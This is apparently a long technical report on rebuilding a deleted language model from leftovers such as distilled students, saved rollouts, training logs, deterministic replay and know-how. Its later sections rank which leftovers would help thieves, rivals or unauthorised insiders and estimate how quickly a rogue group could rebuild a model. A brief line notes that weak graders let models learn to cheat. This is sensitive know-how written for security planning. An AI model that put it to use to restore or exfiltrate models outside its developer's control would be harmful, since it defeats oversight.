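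Better coverage seems to help a lot. Alibaba distilled Qwen3-1.7B from its own larger models, starting from a base model trained on 119 languages. Qwen3-1.7B scored 36.1 on the translated AIME problems, beating R1's student, which has about 40 times as many weights. The low scores on writing and open-ended requests are also partly an accident of timing, because the texts came from before the last stage of R1's training, which targeted those skills.

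Rare knowledge is harder to pass on. A few billion tokens cover only a small part of what a large model knows, and the student can learn facts missing from the saved text only through its own pre-training. Small models can also store fewer facts. R1's 32-billion-weight Qwen student scored 1.5 points higher than the 7-billion-weight one on MATH-500, but 13 points higher on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on knowledge.

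There is little direct evidence about how much survives for long tasks. DeepSeek's texts were nearly all single exchanges, and it trained the students on at most 32,768 tokens at a time. The company warns that such data may limit R1 in longer conversations. An agent that works on a software project for a day produces far more than 32,768 tokens, reacts to the results of its actions and has to recover from its own errors. Training on another model's successful attempts should help least with that recovery.

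The gap in mathematics closed quickly. In April 2025, three months after R1's release, *DeepDistill* (2025) reported that a student with 72 billion weights, trained only on texts, scored 79.2 on AIME 2024, against R1's 79.8. The student was still about 6 points behind R1 on GPQA Diamond. Differences of a point or two on AIME are not meaningful, because the contest has only 30 questions. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reported that one of R1's students scored anywhere from 60 to 80 when given the same test repeatedly. DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts per question, which removes most of this noise from its figures.

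### Saved outputs as a leftover

A developer that has deleted a model without ever training a student from it may still have everything needed to train that student. The most useful saved outputs are rollouts from reinforcement learning, because they contain full reasoning and usually a score. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers in total. If the answers averaged 5,000 tokens, they would take up roughly 100 GB as plain text. The 804,745 texts DeepSeek used to train the students take up about 17 GB, a fortieth of the size of R1's weights at 8 bits.

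Rollouts from late in training are more valuable than early ones because they show much more of the final model's ability. R1-Zero solved 15.6% of AIME problems at the start of its run and 77.9% at the end. Someone rebuilding the model can use the rollouts' scores to discard the failures, as DeepSeek did.

Synthetic training data is text that a model wrote for training itself or another model. Developers can easily overlook this data when they delete the model because it belongs to a different project. Alibaba, for example, had an intermediate version of Qwen3 answer questions, kept the good answers and used them in the next training stage. A developer that deletes a model but keeps its successor's training data may still have a selection of the deleted model's best answers.

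Evaluation transcripts are a smaller source. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each question in AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, or about 14,600 answers, which is under 2% of the number it used for distillation. A student trained on them would also get inflated scores on those tests, so it would look closer to the deleted model than it is. Transcripts of safety tests also need care because any dangerous answers in them are dangerous even if nobody rebuilds the model.

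User logs cover the widest range of tasks, including the languages, writing and everyday requests that R1's students handled badly. They rarely come with reliable scores. They also contain a lot of personal information, though courts sometimes order companies to keep them. For a popular model, the logs could easily be thousands of times larger than DeepSeek's collection, so a rebuilder could discard most of them and still have enough.

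Some outputs can't be deleted because users have published them. DeepSeek reports that the web pages in the pre-training data of DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, included a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. It says it didn't add them on purpose. Such pages aren't enough to rebuild any particular model, but they pass on some of its abilities to every later model that trains on them.

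In all of these cases, a student learns only what the saved outputs show, whereas a fine-tuned version of the model can keep an ability that its owners trained it to hide. If the model always refused a certain kind of request, its logs contain only refusals for those requests, and a student trained on them has to get the underlying ability from somewhere else.

### Can rollouts replace reinforcement learning?

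A developer might delete the final model but overlook its base model and the rollouts. DeepSeek effectively tested this case while making R1. It first gave DeepSeek-V3's base model a small round of fine-tuning and a long stage of reinforcement learning. The resulting intermediate checkpoint wrote the 600,000 reasoning texts. DeepSeek then trained the original base model on those texts and about 200,000 others, without reinforcement learning.

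| Test | After reinforcement learning | Base model retrained on saved texts | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| SimpleQA (rare facts) | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The retrained base model matched or slightly beat the checkpoint on reasoning, so the texts contained essentially all the reasoning ability that the checkpoint had gained from reinforcement learning. It scored a few points lower on knowledge. The final column shows the effect of a second stage of reinforcement learning, which came after the texts were written. Someone rebuilding the model would also need outputs from that stage to recover the gain on open-ended requests.

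Retraining also took little compute. Two or three passes over 4.3 billion tokens amount to less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens the base model had already been trained on. At the efficiency of the pre-training run, those passes would take about 1,500 to 2,300 GPU-hours. DeepSeek puts the whole of R1's training, excluding R1-Zero, at 41,000 GPU-hours.

A result from Alibaba may explain why this works so well. On AIME 2024, reinforcement learning raised a model's average score from 55.0 to 67.6 but left the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts at 90.0%. The model had become more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, and a base model can learn that reliability from a set of good examples.

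Reinforcement learning at the frontier has changed since then. R1's mostly used problems with one checkable answer, and DeepSeek says it did little of it for software engineering because the tests took too long. Companies now train agents on much longer tasks, and an agent may learn things that are hard to pick up from transcripts, such as when to give up on a plan. DeepSeek also sampled its texts specifically for retraining, so they were probably cleaner than the rollouts left in a training run's logs. Rollouts might therefore recover less of a 2026 model's reinforcement learning than of R1's. Still, the experiment means that leaving behind both a base model and a good set of rollouts is far more dangerous than leaving only one of them, because the rollouts could save much of the compute that a rebuilder with only the base model would still need.

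### Can a small student seed a large model?

It is easy to make a student bigger without changing what it does. Suppose that one of its internal units has the output $h$ and feeds into the next layer through the weight $w$. An engineer can replace the unit with two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, and the result stays the same:

$$\frac{w}{2}\,h + \frac{w}{2}\,h = w\,h.$$

The engineer can also add whole layers that at first pass their input along unchanged. Repeating these steps could expand a student with 32 billion weights to the size of its teacher. The enlarged model would start out exactly as capable as the student but cost more to run. Further training could then use the added weights, and would probably take somewhat less compute than training a model from random numbers. But any of the teacher's knowledge that the student lacks would have to come from the training data.

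A more promising use for a student is to teach a large base model that somebody already has. Alibaba did something close to this with Qwen3-235B, the largest Qwen3 model. It started the model's reasoning training with a small set of answers written by QwQ-32B, an earlier model about a seventh of the size. Then 170 steps of reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems raised the large model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1, above QwQ-32B's 79.5.

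*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* uses small models in a different way. The researchers took a model with 4 billion weights from before and after reinforcement learning and used the difference between the two to guide a model with 8 billion. One simple way to do this is to shift the large model's predictions by the change in the small one's:

$$\log \tilde p(v) = \log p_{\text{large}}(v) + \log p_{\text{small, after}}(v) - \log p_{\text{small, before}}(v) + \text{constant}.$$

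The shifted predictions $\tilde p$ then replace the teacher in on-policy distillation. Each training step took 1,043 seconds, 20% longer than with an ordinary teacher. A distilled student and the open model it started from would also make a before-and-after pair, so somebody could try to transfer a deleted teacher's reasoning this way. But a factor of two in size is much smaller than the factor of 20 between R1 and its 32-billion-weight student.

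*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) describes a related method for distilling a large model into small ones. The method can use the teacher as it was before reinforcement learning as a reference. That earlier version would probably survive the deletion, but the method also needs the final teacher, so it would be useful only before the deletion.

This makes a student much more valuable to someone who has a large base model. Many organizations do, since companies have released open models with hundreds of billions of weights. The rebuilt model would have the base model's knowledge and something like the deleted model's reasoning, which may be close enough to the original for many purposes.

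### An unreleased teacher with public students

Llama 4 Behemoth is the best-known case of a model that outsiders can reach only through its students. In April 2025, Meta made Llama 4 Maverick and Scout available for download but only previewed Behemoth, which it described as its most powerful model yet and a teacher for the other two. *Meta releases Llama 4 models, claiming superior performance*, from DeepLearning.AI, lists Behemoth at 2 trillion weights, Maverick at 400 billion and Scout at 109 billion.

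Behemoth taught its students much earlier in training than R1 did. Composio's *Notes on Llama 4* quotes Meta's explanation that Maverick learned from Behemoth during pre-training, for most of its training data. The loss combined soft targets, which are the teacher's probabilities, with hard targets, which are the tokens that actually came next in the text. In general form,

$$L = \lambda\,L_{\text{soft}} + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{hard}},$$

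and Meta varied the balance $\lambda$ as training went on. This exposes the student to the teacher's predictions about nearly every subject in the training data, so it should pass on more breadth than 800,000 texts that are mostly about mathematics and code.

Meta says that distillation substantially improved Maverick's results. Outsiders can't check how much of Behemoth Maverick kept, because they can't run Behemoth. If Meta deleted Behemoth, downloaded copies of Maverick and Scout would be unaffected. Meta might also have stored Behemoth's predictions, since it needed them for so much text. Storing predictions for 32 tokens at each position would take about 192 TB per trillion training tokens, and anyone who had them could train another student in the same way.

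### What the distillation allegations add

The US government has made some of the largest claims about how much capability a model's outputs carry. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory published in September by the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 (see also Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say it greatly shortened development and cut costs. Moonshot, for instance, allegedly used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

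DeepSeek needed only 4.3 billion tokens to give its students most of R1's reasoning, so the alleged volume, billions of tokens from a stronger model, could teach a great deal. But the agencies describe what the companies took and don't measure what they gained from it. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the American outputs, and the advisory reports no such comparison.

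Parts of the case against DeepSeek are also hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The advisory says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, long after the first R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but distilling GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 can't explain how good the original R1 was.

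DeepSeek's statement about OpenAI's answers on web pages predates the advisory and concerns the pre-training of its base model, so it doesn't rule out deliberate distillation at other stages. The NSA, CISA and FBI accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to the scale of these campaigns and the violation of American companies' terms of use. Neither the scale nor the violation shows how much the resulting models gained.

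The accused companies had strong base models, large clusters and experienced researchers of their own. Even if every allegation is true, their success would show that outputs are valuable to a group with those resources, but it would be weak evidence of what a small group could do with the same texts. A developer's own archive is richer than anything its customers can collect, because it can include unedited reasoning, scores and token probabilities. The controlled experiments by DeepSeek and Alibaba are better evidence of what such an archive could restore, and they show that saved text can transfer most of a model's reasoning to another capable model.

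## What can be rebuilt from training data, code and records alone?

Even if a developer deletes every set of weights, including the checkpoints, fine-tuned versions and distilled student models, anyone with the training data, code, records and enough compute can try to train the model again. Normally the result would be a similar model with different weights. But if the records are complete and the software always rounds numbers in the same way, a second run can reproduce the deleted weights bit for bit.

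### What an exact replay needs

Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a replay has to match the original at every step. It needs the same starting weights, the same data in the same order and batches, the same learning rates and the same random choices. The random numbers don't have to be saved, because a program generates them from a seed, a short number that always produces the same sequence. In pre-training, the starting weights also come from a seed.

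*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) tested whether a log of these inputs is enough. The purpose was to remove examples from a trained model by replaying the run without them. For each small batch, the program logged 32 bytes, including the seed, the learning rate and the batch's place in the run, and listed the batch's examples in a separate file. The tests covered further training of three open models, each on a single GPU.

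| Model | Weights compared | Original training | Replay | Size of the log and list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 162 million | 370 seconds | 320 seconds | 1.3 MB |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.5 billion | 1,723 seconds | 1,720 seconds | 1.0 MB |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.8 billion | 3,183 seconds | 3,192 seconds | 4.1 MB |

In all three tests, the rebuilt weights and optimizer state matched the originals exactly. The log is much smaller than the largest model's 11.1 GB checkpoint, but rebuilding a model from it also requires the data and the starting weights. Replaying the log also saves no compute, since the two larger replays took about as long as the original training.

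Even the way examples are grouped into batches affects the final weights. Abdullah X removed between 0.1% and 5% of the smallest model's training examples and trained on the rest. Two separate runs that kept the remaining examples in their original positions produced identical weights, but a run that packed the same examples into new batches produced different weights.

The method works only if the developer sets up the logging before training begins. Abdullah X also tested it on only one GPU at a time, whereas a frontier run uses thousands.

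### Why identical runs drift apart

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give an example in single precision, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven significant digits:

$$(10^8 + 10^{-6}) - 10^8 = 0, \qquad (10^8 - 10^8) + 10^{-6} = 10^{-6}.$$

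When a computer adds a small number to a much larger one, rounding can erase the small number, so the order of addition can change the result. A GPU splits big sums among many processing units, and in the fastest mode each unit adds its share whenever it finishes. The order therefore varies from run to run, which changes the last digits of the gradients.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes further problems with replaying training on different hardware. A chip can calculate $a \times b + c$ with one rounding or two. Processors from different makers can produce different random numbers from the same seed. Ordinary data-loading programs change the order of the text when the number of GPUs changes.

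Changing the number of GPUs also changes how the sums are split. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *CertiSum* that dividing an 8-billion-weight model among four GPUs instead of two changed some of its next-token predictions before any training had taken place. About 18 times as many predictions changed in a 4-bit format as in the usual 16-bit one. Exact replay may therefore get harder as developers adopt low-precision training to save money.

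Training carries every small difference into the next step. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs with the same configuration end as meaningfully different models, and a retrained model gets some examples wrong that the earlier model got right. Their overall scores could still be almost the same. Rounding differences prevent an exact reconstruction, but they matter little to someone who only wants a model of about equal capability.

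### How far deterministic training has come

Developers can remove this variation by fixing the order of operations, which is called deterministic training. They mostly use it to find bugs, because two runs that should match are easy to compare. But in FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for one of the main calculations in a language model, the deterministic mode reduces the speed of the gradient calculation by up to 37.9%. Qiang and colleagues rearranged the work and made the gradient calculation up to 1.28 times as fast. They also report that deterministic training is increasingly standard practice in industry.

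*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its 1.6-trillion-weight model and a smaller one, describes deterministic code for training and inference, with very little loss of speed. Rounding differences alone therefore no longer rule out an exact replay at that scale. But the report doesn't show that DeepSeek could replay the whole run, which would also require the exact data order, the seeds and the old software versions.

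Making results match across different machines slows training more than repeating a run on the same setup. Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model for 200 steps on AMD and Nvidia chips and got identical weights and optimizer states. Their method made training steps 11.8% to 60.5% slower on larger inputs. They list a reported slowdown of 2% for Megatron Core, Nvidia's training software, which can repeat a run only with the same setup.

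The longest test so far is Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained from scratch on 400 billion tokens. A single seed determined the starting weights and the order of the text. Engineering problems split the run into seven parts. After each restart, the team checked that the repeated steps matched by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of the model's full state, and confirmed that they did. The calculation gives the same result on Nvidia GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple chips. Training took about 32,000 GPU-hours, roughly five times what optimized software would have needed.

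Gensyn also published a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so outsiders can divide the run among many machines and check the pieces separately. The company expects people to audit the run this way. Without the checkpoints, a rebuilder would have to compute all 80,957 steps in sequence. They could use the published hashes to confirm that the replay was correct, but could not compute the weights from them.

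In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) are more skeptical about production systems. Their tool compares training runs at ByteDance bit by bit, and they consider full determinism across all the software there too burdensome, if not infeasible. Still, they could match runs more often than they expected, even when the code had changed somewhat between them. In one case, a faulty run and a correct one had identical losses at step 3,080, but the losses began to differ at the next step, when a bug corrupted part of the model.

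Reinforcement learning is harder to replay, because the model generates much of its own training data. If rounding changes one token of a rollout, the rest of the rollout can change too. The programs that generate rollouts and those that train the model on them also tend to compute different probabilities for the same text. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) measures this mismatch, and *Detent* (2026) lists four projects that have made the probabilities match exactly.

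Here too, the main obstacle is the amount of computing required. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts how Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, got identical outputs from a language model in 1,000 repeated runs. According to Rhyner and colleagues, the company's method takes 1.6 to 2.1 times as long as ordinary execution. The developers of SGLang, a program for running models, reduced the slowdown to about 34% and helped extend the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. Tasks that depend on live websites or outside services would still be hard to reproduce, because those sites and services change. But if every rollout survived in order, with its scores and token probabilities, a replay could train on the saved text instead of generating it again.

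A developer that trains deterministically and keeps all of its data, code and logs may be able to recreate a deleted model exactly by training it again. If one input is missing, such as the data order, the new run will almost certainly produce different weights. The developer would then have only what it needs to train a similar model, as most other developers do after deleting their weights.

### What the leftovers save in a new run

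A new training run has to repeat the original's computation, except where saved rollouts can replace some of the reinforcement learning. Data, code and records mainly spare the rebuilder the work that comes before training. They can also reduce the total compute needed by preventing failed runs and making many small experiments unnecessary.

The Open-1B team avoided most of the data preparation by combining four public collections with about 450 billion tokens in total. Their makers had already done most of the quality filtering and removed many duplicates, so the team added only three simple filters. One filter kept about a quarter of a collection of educational web pages. Without the filtered version, a rebuilder would need to obtain and score about four times as much text to get that part of the data.

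Ordinary web text is probably the easiest part of a frontier model's training data to replace, because good public collections exist. Licensed archives, expert-written answers and customer data take longer to replace, and some may be impossible to obtain. Synthetic data written by the deleted model can also transfer some of its abilities to a new model trained on it. A leftover dataset therefore saves the most work if it contains material that a rebuilder can't download.

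A data mixture is a short list of percentages giving each source's share of the training data. Open-1B's was two-thirds general web pages, 13% educational pages, 12% code, and 8% mathematics and science, because those were the relative sizes of the collections. Developers who want the best possible mixture have to compare many candidates, usually by training small models on them. A rebuilder who has the list can skip those comparisons. A rebuilder can also copy the hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate and batch size that developers choose before training, and avoid the many trial runs needed to find good ones for a large model.

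A training recipe that worked once may not work as well in a different setup. Gensyn's team started from the published recipe for OLMo 2, but changed the architecture and used 8-bit arithmetic to offset some of the overhead of reproducibility. They followed the OLMo team's advice on stability, but the gradients still began to grow slowly at around 116 billion tokens because the 8-bit attention code produced zero gradients for one group of weights. The problem became visible only after more than a quarter of the planned training, so a rebuilder who didn't know about it could waste a lot of compute.

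Another fault appeared after about 2,000 steps, when the gradients in the first part of the model exploded. The team ruled out five possible causes by replacing each component in turn, then traced the problem to the way the program scaled weights before rounding them to 8 bits. The fix made each step about 2% slower, while turning off the 8-bit arithmetic would have made it about 70% slower. Donaghy and colleagues found no earlier published description of the fault. Someone rebuilding the model from the final code would get the fix automatically, but would need the record of the failure to know why it was there and what not to change.

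These examples come from a small model, and few companies publish what their failed experiments cost. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million of compute for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, but said this excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), compares this figure with analysts' estimates that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Hardware serves many projects, so the difference doesn't measure what the research behind one model cost. But it suggests that the final run can be a small part of a developer's spending, and that good records could save a rebuilder more than the price of that run.

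A rebuilder still has to pay for the training, however good the recipe is. Open-1B scored 50.1 on a set of ten tests, while OLMo 2 1B scored 61.5 at the end of its pre-training. Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as many tokens and attributes the gap to this. The 8-bit arithmetic probably contributed too, because Open-1B's prediction error ended up about 0.2 higher than that of a 16-bit version trained on the same text. Gensyn made both choices to save compute, and the published recipe couldn't make up for their effect on the model.

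Reinforcement-learning tasks and their graders are harder to value. The task list can be short, as with the 3,995 problems Alibaba used for its largest Qwen3 model. If each problem has one correct answer, the grader is a simple program that compares answers. For an agent that fixes software, each task also needs a working copy of the software, tests that recognize a correct repair, and protection against shortcuts that pass the tests without solving the problem. These take skilled people a long time to build, and a model trained with a weak grader can learn to cheat.

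DeepSeek-V4's post-training shows that a large model may need tasks and graders for many different areas. DeepSeek first trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, programming and agent work. Each went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with its own success criteria. The company then used these experts as teachers for one combined model. A rebuilder with the code but not the tasks and graders would have to create new ones for every area. No published experiment seems to measure how much time or compute a rebuilder would save by having the originals. Since companies now put much more effort into reinforcement learning, the savings could easily be larger than those from having clean web text.

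### Can the know-how be deleted too?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts to study how algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI models, could leak. A company can keep a model's weights as files on a few secure servers, but insights are in code, documents, messages and people's memories, often all at once. For example, a training recipe may exist in a program, an internal report and the memories of developers who can explain it.

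The RAND report is about theft, but the features that make an insight easy to steal also make it hard to delete. An engineer can erase a code repository, but not what the people who wrote it remember. Some insights fit into a few sentences, while others need tens of thousands of lines of code. Deleting the code should do much more damage to the long ones, because nobody remembers that many lines exactly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to pass on. They cite the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, as a transformative idea compact enough to leak in a casual conversation.

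How much compute can know-how save? According to the RAND report, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If $C_0$ is the compute needed at the start, the amount needed after $t$ months is

$$C(t) = C_0 \cdot 2^{-t/8}.$$

After a year, this comes to about 35% of the original compute, and after two years to an eighth. If the deleted model used secret techniques a year ahead of the public ones, then by this formula a rebuilder who knew them would need about a third as much compute as one who didn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a wider range, also from a 2024 study, in which the compute needed falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year.

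Newer work suggests that these averages are a poor guide to the value of a particular company's secrets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the estimated efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes, the move from an older type of network to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes help more at larger scale, so much of the measured progress may have come from growing compute budgets rather than a steady supply of new ideas. Both changes are also public, and a company's unpublished techniques could save far less compute than the average implies, or far more if one of them is as important as the transformer. The estimates also stop in 2023, before developers had trained models to reason at length with reinforcement learning.

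An insight loses value as other people discover it or find something better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. Know-how is useless to someone who lacks the compute, data and engineers to apply it. People who have all three can use it to restore a deleted model and to train every later one. A developer that deletes a model but keeps its staff and cluster still has nearly everything it needs to train a comparable one.

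### Can weights work without the code?

Conversely, a weight file can survive without the architecture description or the serving code. This can happen when somebody steals only the weights, or when a developer deletes a project's software but overlooks an archived checkpoint.

A commenter in the online forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* points out that a weight file normally lists every matrix with its size and often a helpful name. A specialist can work out much of the structure from these. The file may not specify the activation function, a simple formula that the model applies to intermediate results. If the model uses one of the common functions throughout, a rebuilder can try each and see which gives the best test scores.

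DeepSeek-V4's design shows what else a file might leave out. The model carries information between layers in several parallel streams and learns how to mix them. With $n$ streams, three sets of mixing values contain $n$, $n$ and $n^2$ numbers. The report mentions a matrix multiplication with 24 outputs for this purpose, which fits $n = 4$:

$$4 + 4 + 4^2 = 24.$$

Somebody who knew this technique could probably recognize it from the number 24. But the model also adjusts the $n^2$ values by repeating a procedure 20 times, and the matrix sizes don't show the number of repetitions. In the model's first few layers, a fixed formula decides which of many small sub-networks should process each token. The file would contain the sub-networks but no learned weights for choosing among them, so the rebuilder would have to find the formula some other way.

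How hard it is to rebuild a model depends on whether the rebuilder can test each guess about its design separately. Suppose that ten design choices are unknown and each has five plausible options. If every correct guess visibly improves the model's predictions, 50 tests are enough to settle them all. If the model produces nonsense until all ten are right, the rebuilder might have to try up to $5^{10}$ combinations, or nearly 10 million. Real models are probably somewhere in between. A slightly wrong formula may only make the output worse, and a little fine-tuning might repair it, whereas sending tokens to the wrong sub-networks could ruin the output.

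Another commenter in the discussion guesses that reconstructing the missing code could take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the architecture contains. This wide range mostly shows how little anyone has tested this. The same commenter notes that getting Google's open model Gemma to work properly took considerable effort, even with a paper describing it and a faulty program to start from.

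The rebuilder also needs the tokenizer, which converts text into token numbers and back. Open-1B's has 128,256 entries. Without it, the model's input and output would be only numbers, though a specialist might eventually decode them from patterns in the output. Developers usually store the tokenizer as a small separate file that many teams copy, so it is likely to survive.

All of these obstacles are smaller if the architecture is close to a published one, because existing software may then run the weights with few changes. They nearly disappear if someone who worked on the model can help. The weights also reveal some of the techniques behind the model, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, so they may help a specialist reconstruct part of the missing code.

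## Which leftovers would help a thief or an insider most?

Almost anyone would rank the final weights first, because running a model costs so much less than training it again. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, whereas GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million to train.

The final weights would help most, and the ranking of the other leftovers depends on what the thief or insider already has. An outsider with a few rented servers can run a finished model but can't train a large one. A rival company or a state may have a large cluster, its own data and its own engineers. An employee who leaves with files has years of experience but loses access to the cluster. A group that stays inside the lab still has access to the cluster, the code and its colleagues.

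### The leftovers of a trillion-weight model

Suppose a company deletes the final weights of a model that has a trillion weights and uses 50 billion of them for each token. The company pre-trained the model on 20 trillion tokens and spent a third of the total compute on post-training.

| Leftover | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights at 16 bits | $10^{12} \times 2$ bytes | 2 TB |
| Final weights at 4 bits | $10^{12} \times 0.5$ bytes | 0.5 TB |
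| Full training state | $10^{12} \times 14$ bytes | 14 TB |
| Student with 30 billion weights, at 16 bits | $3 \times 10^{10} \times 2$ bytes | 60 GB |
| Saved outputs, 10 billion tokens | $10^{10} \times 4$ bytes | 40 GB |
| Training text, 20 trillion tokens | $2 \times 10^{13} \times 4$ bytes | 80 TB |

The training state takes 14 bytes per weight, 2 for the working copy and 12 for the optimizer state. Plain text takes roughly four bytes per token.

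The compute can be scaled up from DeepSeek-V3, whose pre-training took 2.66 million GPU-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion weights in use at a time:

$$2.66 \times \frac{50}{37} \times \frac{20}{14.8} \approx 4.9 \text{ million GPU-hours.}$$

Post-training adds half as much again, about 2.4 million GPU-hours, which brings the total to 7.3 million, or $14.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Many frontier models cost far more, so the proportions are a better guide than the dollar amounts.

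Training the base model on the saved outputs is much cheaper, at about $10,000. Two passes over 10 billion tokens total 20 billion tokens, or 0.1% of the pre-training text, and take about 4,900 GPU-hours.

The next table grades each leftover. "Measured" means researchers measured the effect on other models, because nobody has published such tests on a trillion-weight frontier model.

| Leftover | Grade of reconstruction | Basis for the grade | Further training, in GPU-hours |
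|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights at 16 bits | Exact | By definition | None |
| Final weights at 4 bits | Near | Measured on open models with up to 671 billion weights | None |
| Training state from the end of the last stage | Exact, unless the developer changed the weights afterwards | By definition | None |
| Training state from the end of pre-training | Partial | Measured on Olmo 3 | 2.4 million (assumed) |
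| The same state plus saved outputs | Near for reasoning, uncertain for long agent tasks | Reasoning measured on DeepSeek-R1, the rest a judgment | 4,900 (calculated) |
| Student | Near in mathematics, much weaker in writing and less common languages | Measured on R1's students | None to run it |
| Saved outputs alone | About the same as the student, given a good open model to train | Measured on R1's students | 2,900 for a model with 30 billion weights (calculated) |
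| Training text alone | Partial at best | Judgment | 7.3 million (calculated) |

A leftover's size is a poor guide to its value. The training text is the largest item and helps least on its own, while 40 GB of saved outputs cuts the work left on the base model by a factor of about 500. That estimate relies heavily on one result, DeepSeek's retraining of R1's base model on saved texts. If training on rollouts from long agent tasks is less effective than training on R1's mathematics and programming texts was, somebody would have to repeat some of the 2.4 million GPU-hours of post-training.

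### Why the order changes from party to party

An outsider with little compute needs a leftover that runs as it is. The 16-bit weights need at least 25 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, which in practice means four machines with eight GPUs each, or $64 an hour at $2 per GPU-hour. The 4-bit copy fits on one such machine and costs $16 an hour, with little loss of quality. A fully fine-tuned version or a training state from the end of the last stage would usually be just as useful.

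If no complete copy survives, the outsider's best option is the student model, which runs on a single GPU. Saved outputs are less attractive, because the outsider would have to train an open model on them, and other people have already trained open models on similar texts. Training data and code are nearly worthless to somebody who can't afford the training run.

The base model with saved outputs is a borderline case. An outsider could probably find $10,000 for the chip time. But ordinary training keeps the 14 TB training state in GPU memory. That takes at least 175 GPUs with 80 GB each, and people who know how to run them together. Training only an adapter would need fewer GPUs, though it might recover less of the final model's ability.

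A rival with 20,000 GPUs could complete all 7.3 million GPU-hours of training in about 15 days. The base model would save it 10 of those days, but such a company already has base models of its own. The final weights would still be the most useful leftover, because the rival could run them at once, study them and use them as a teacher for its own models. The next most useful would be material it can't buy or download, such as scored rollouts, reinforcement-learning tasks with their graders, and records of what failed.

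Ordinary training text is among the leftovers least useful to a rival. RAND notes that developers often scrape such data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they don't have exclusive control over it. A small student model wouldn't help much either, unless the rival used it to teach a larger model.

Know-how could be worth more to a rival than the weights of a model that is several months old, because it can improve every model the rival trains afterwards. But a state with a large cluster and few experienced engineers could run stolen weights long before it could make good use of a training recipe.

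Which leftovers would help a departing employee most depends on where that person goes next. Working alone, a former employee knows much more than most outsiders but still needs a copy of the model that runs. At a company with a computing cluster, the most useful files are those nobody can memorize, such as thousands of graded tasks or a large body of code. The employee could also help the new company run an undocumented weight file.

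The group inside the lab lacks only what the company deleted. If the company's leadership changes its mind, it can use the whole cluster to retrain. With the data, code, graders and staff still in place, deleting every set of weights would delay a model of about equal capability by a few weeks in this example. A frontier model with a longer training run would take longer, but the company could still rebuild it.

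A group acting without the company's approval can use only part of the cluster. With 1,000 GPUs, the group would need about 10 months to rebuild the model from the data alone, about 100 days from the base model, and about five hours from the base model and the saved outputs. A developer that watches its cluster for unusual jobs therefore has months to notice the first attempt but only hours to notice the last.

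The ratings below are all judgments. Each assumes that nothing survives except the leftover in that row and whatever the thief or insider already has.

| Leftover | Outsider with little compute | Rival or state with a cluster | Departing employee | Group inside the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete final weights, at any usable precision | High | High | High | High |
| Base model and saved outputs | Medium | High | Medium, or high with a cluster | High |
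| Base model alone | Low | Medium | Low, or medium with a cluster | Medium |
| Student | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Saved outputs alone | Low | High | Low, or high with a cluster | Medium |
| Tasks, graders, code and records | Low | High | Low, or high with a cluster | High |
| Ordinary training text | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The inside group's rating for saved outputs is lower than the rival's because the lab that made the deleted model can usually produce similar outputs with another of its models. A lab that deleted its only strong model would value the saved outputs more.

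### Which leftovers are less well guarded?

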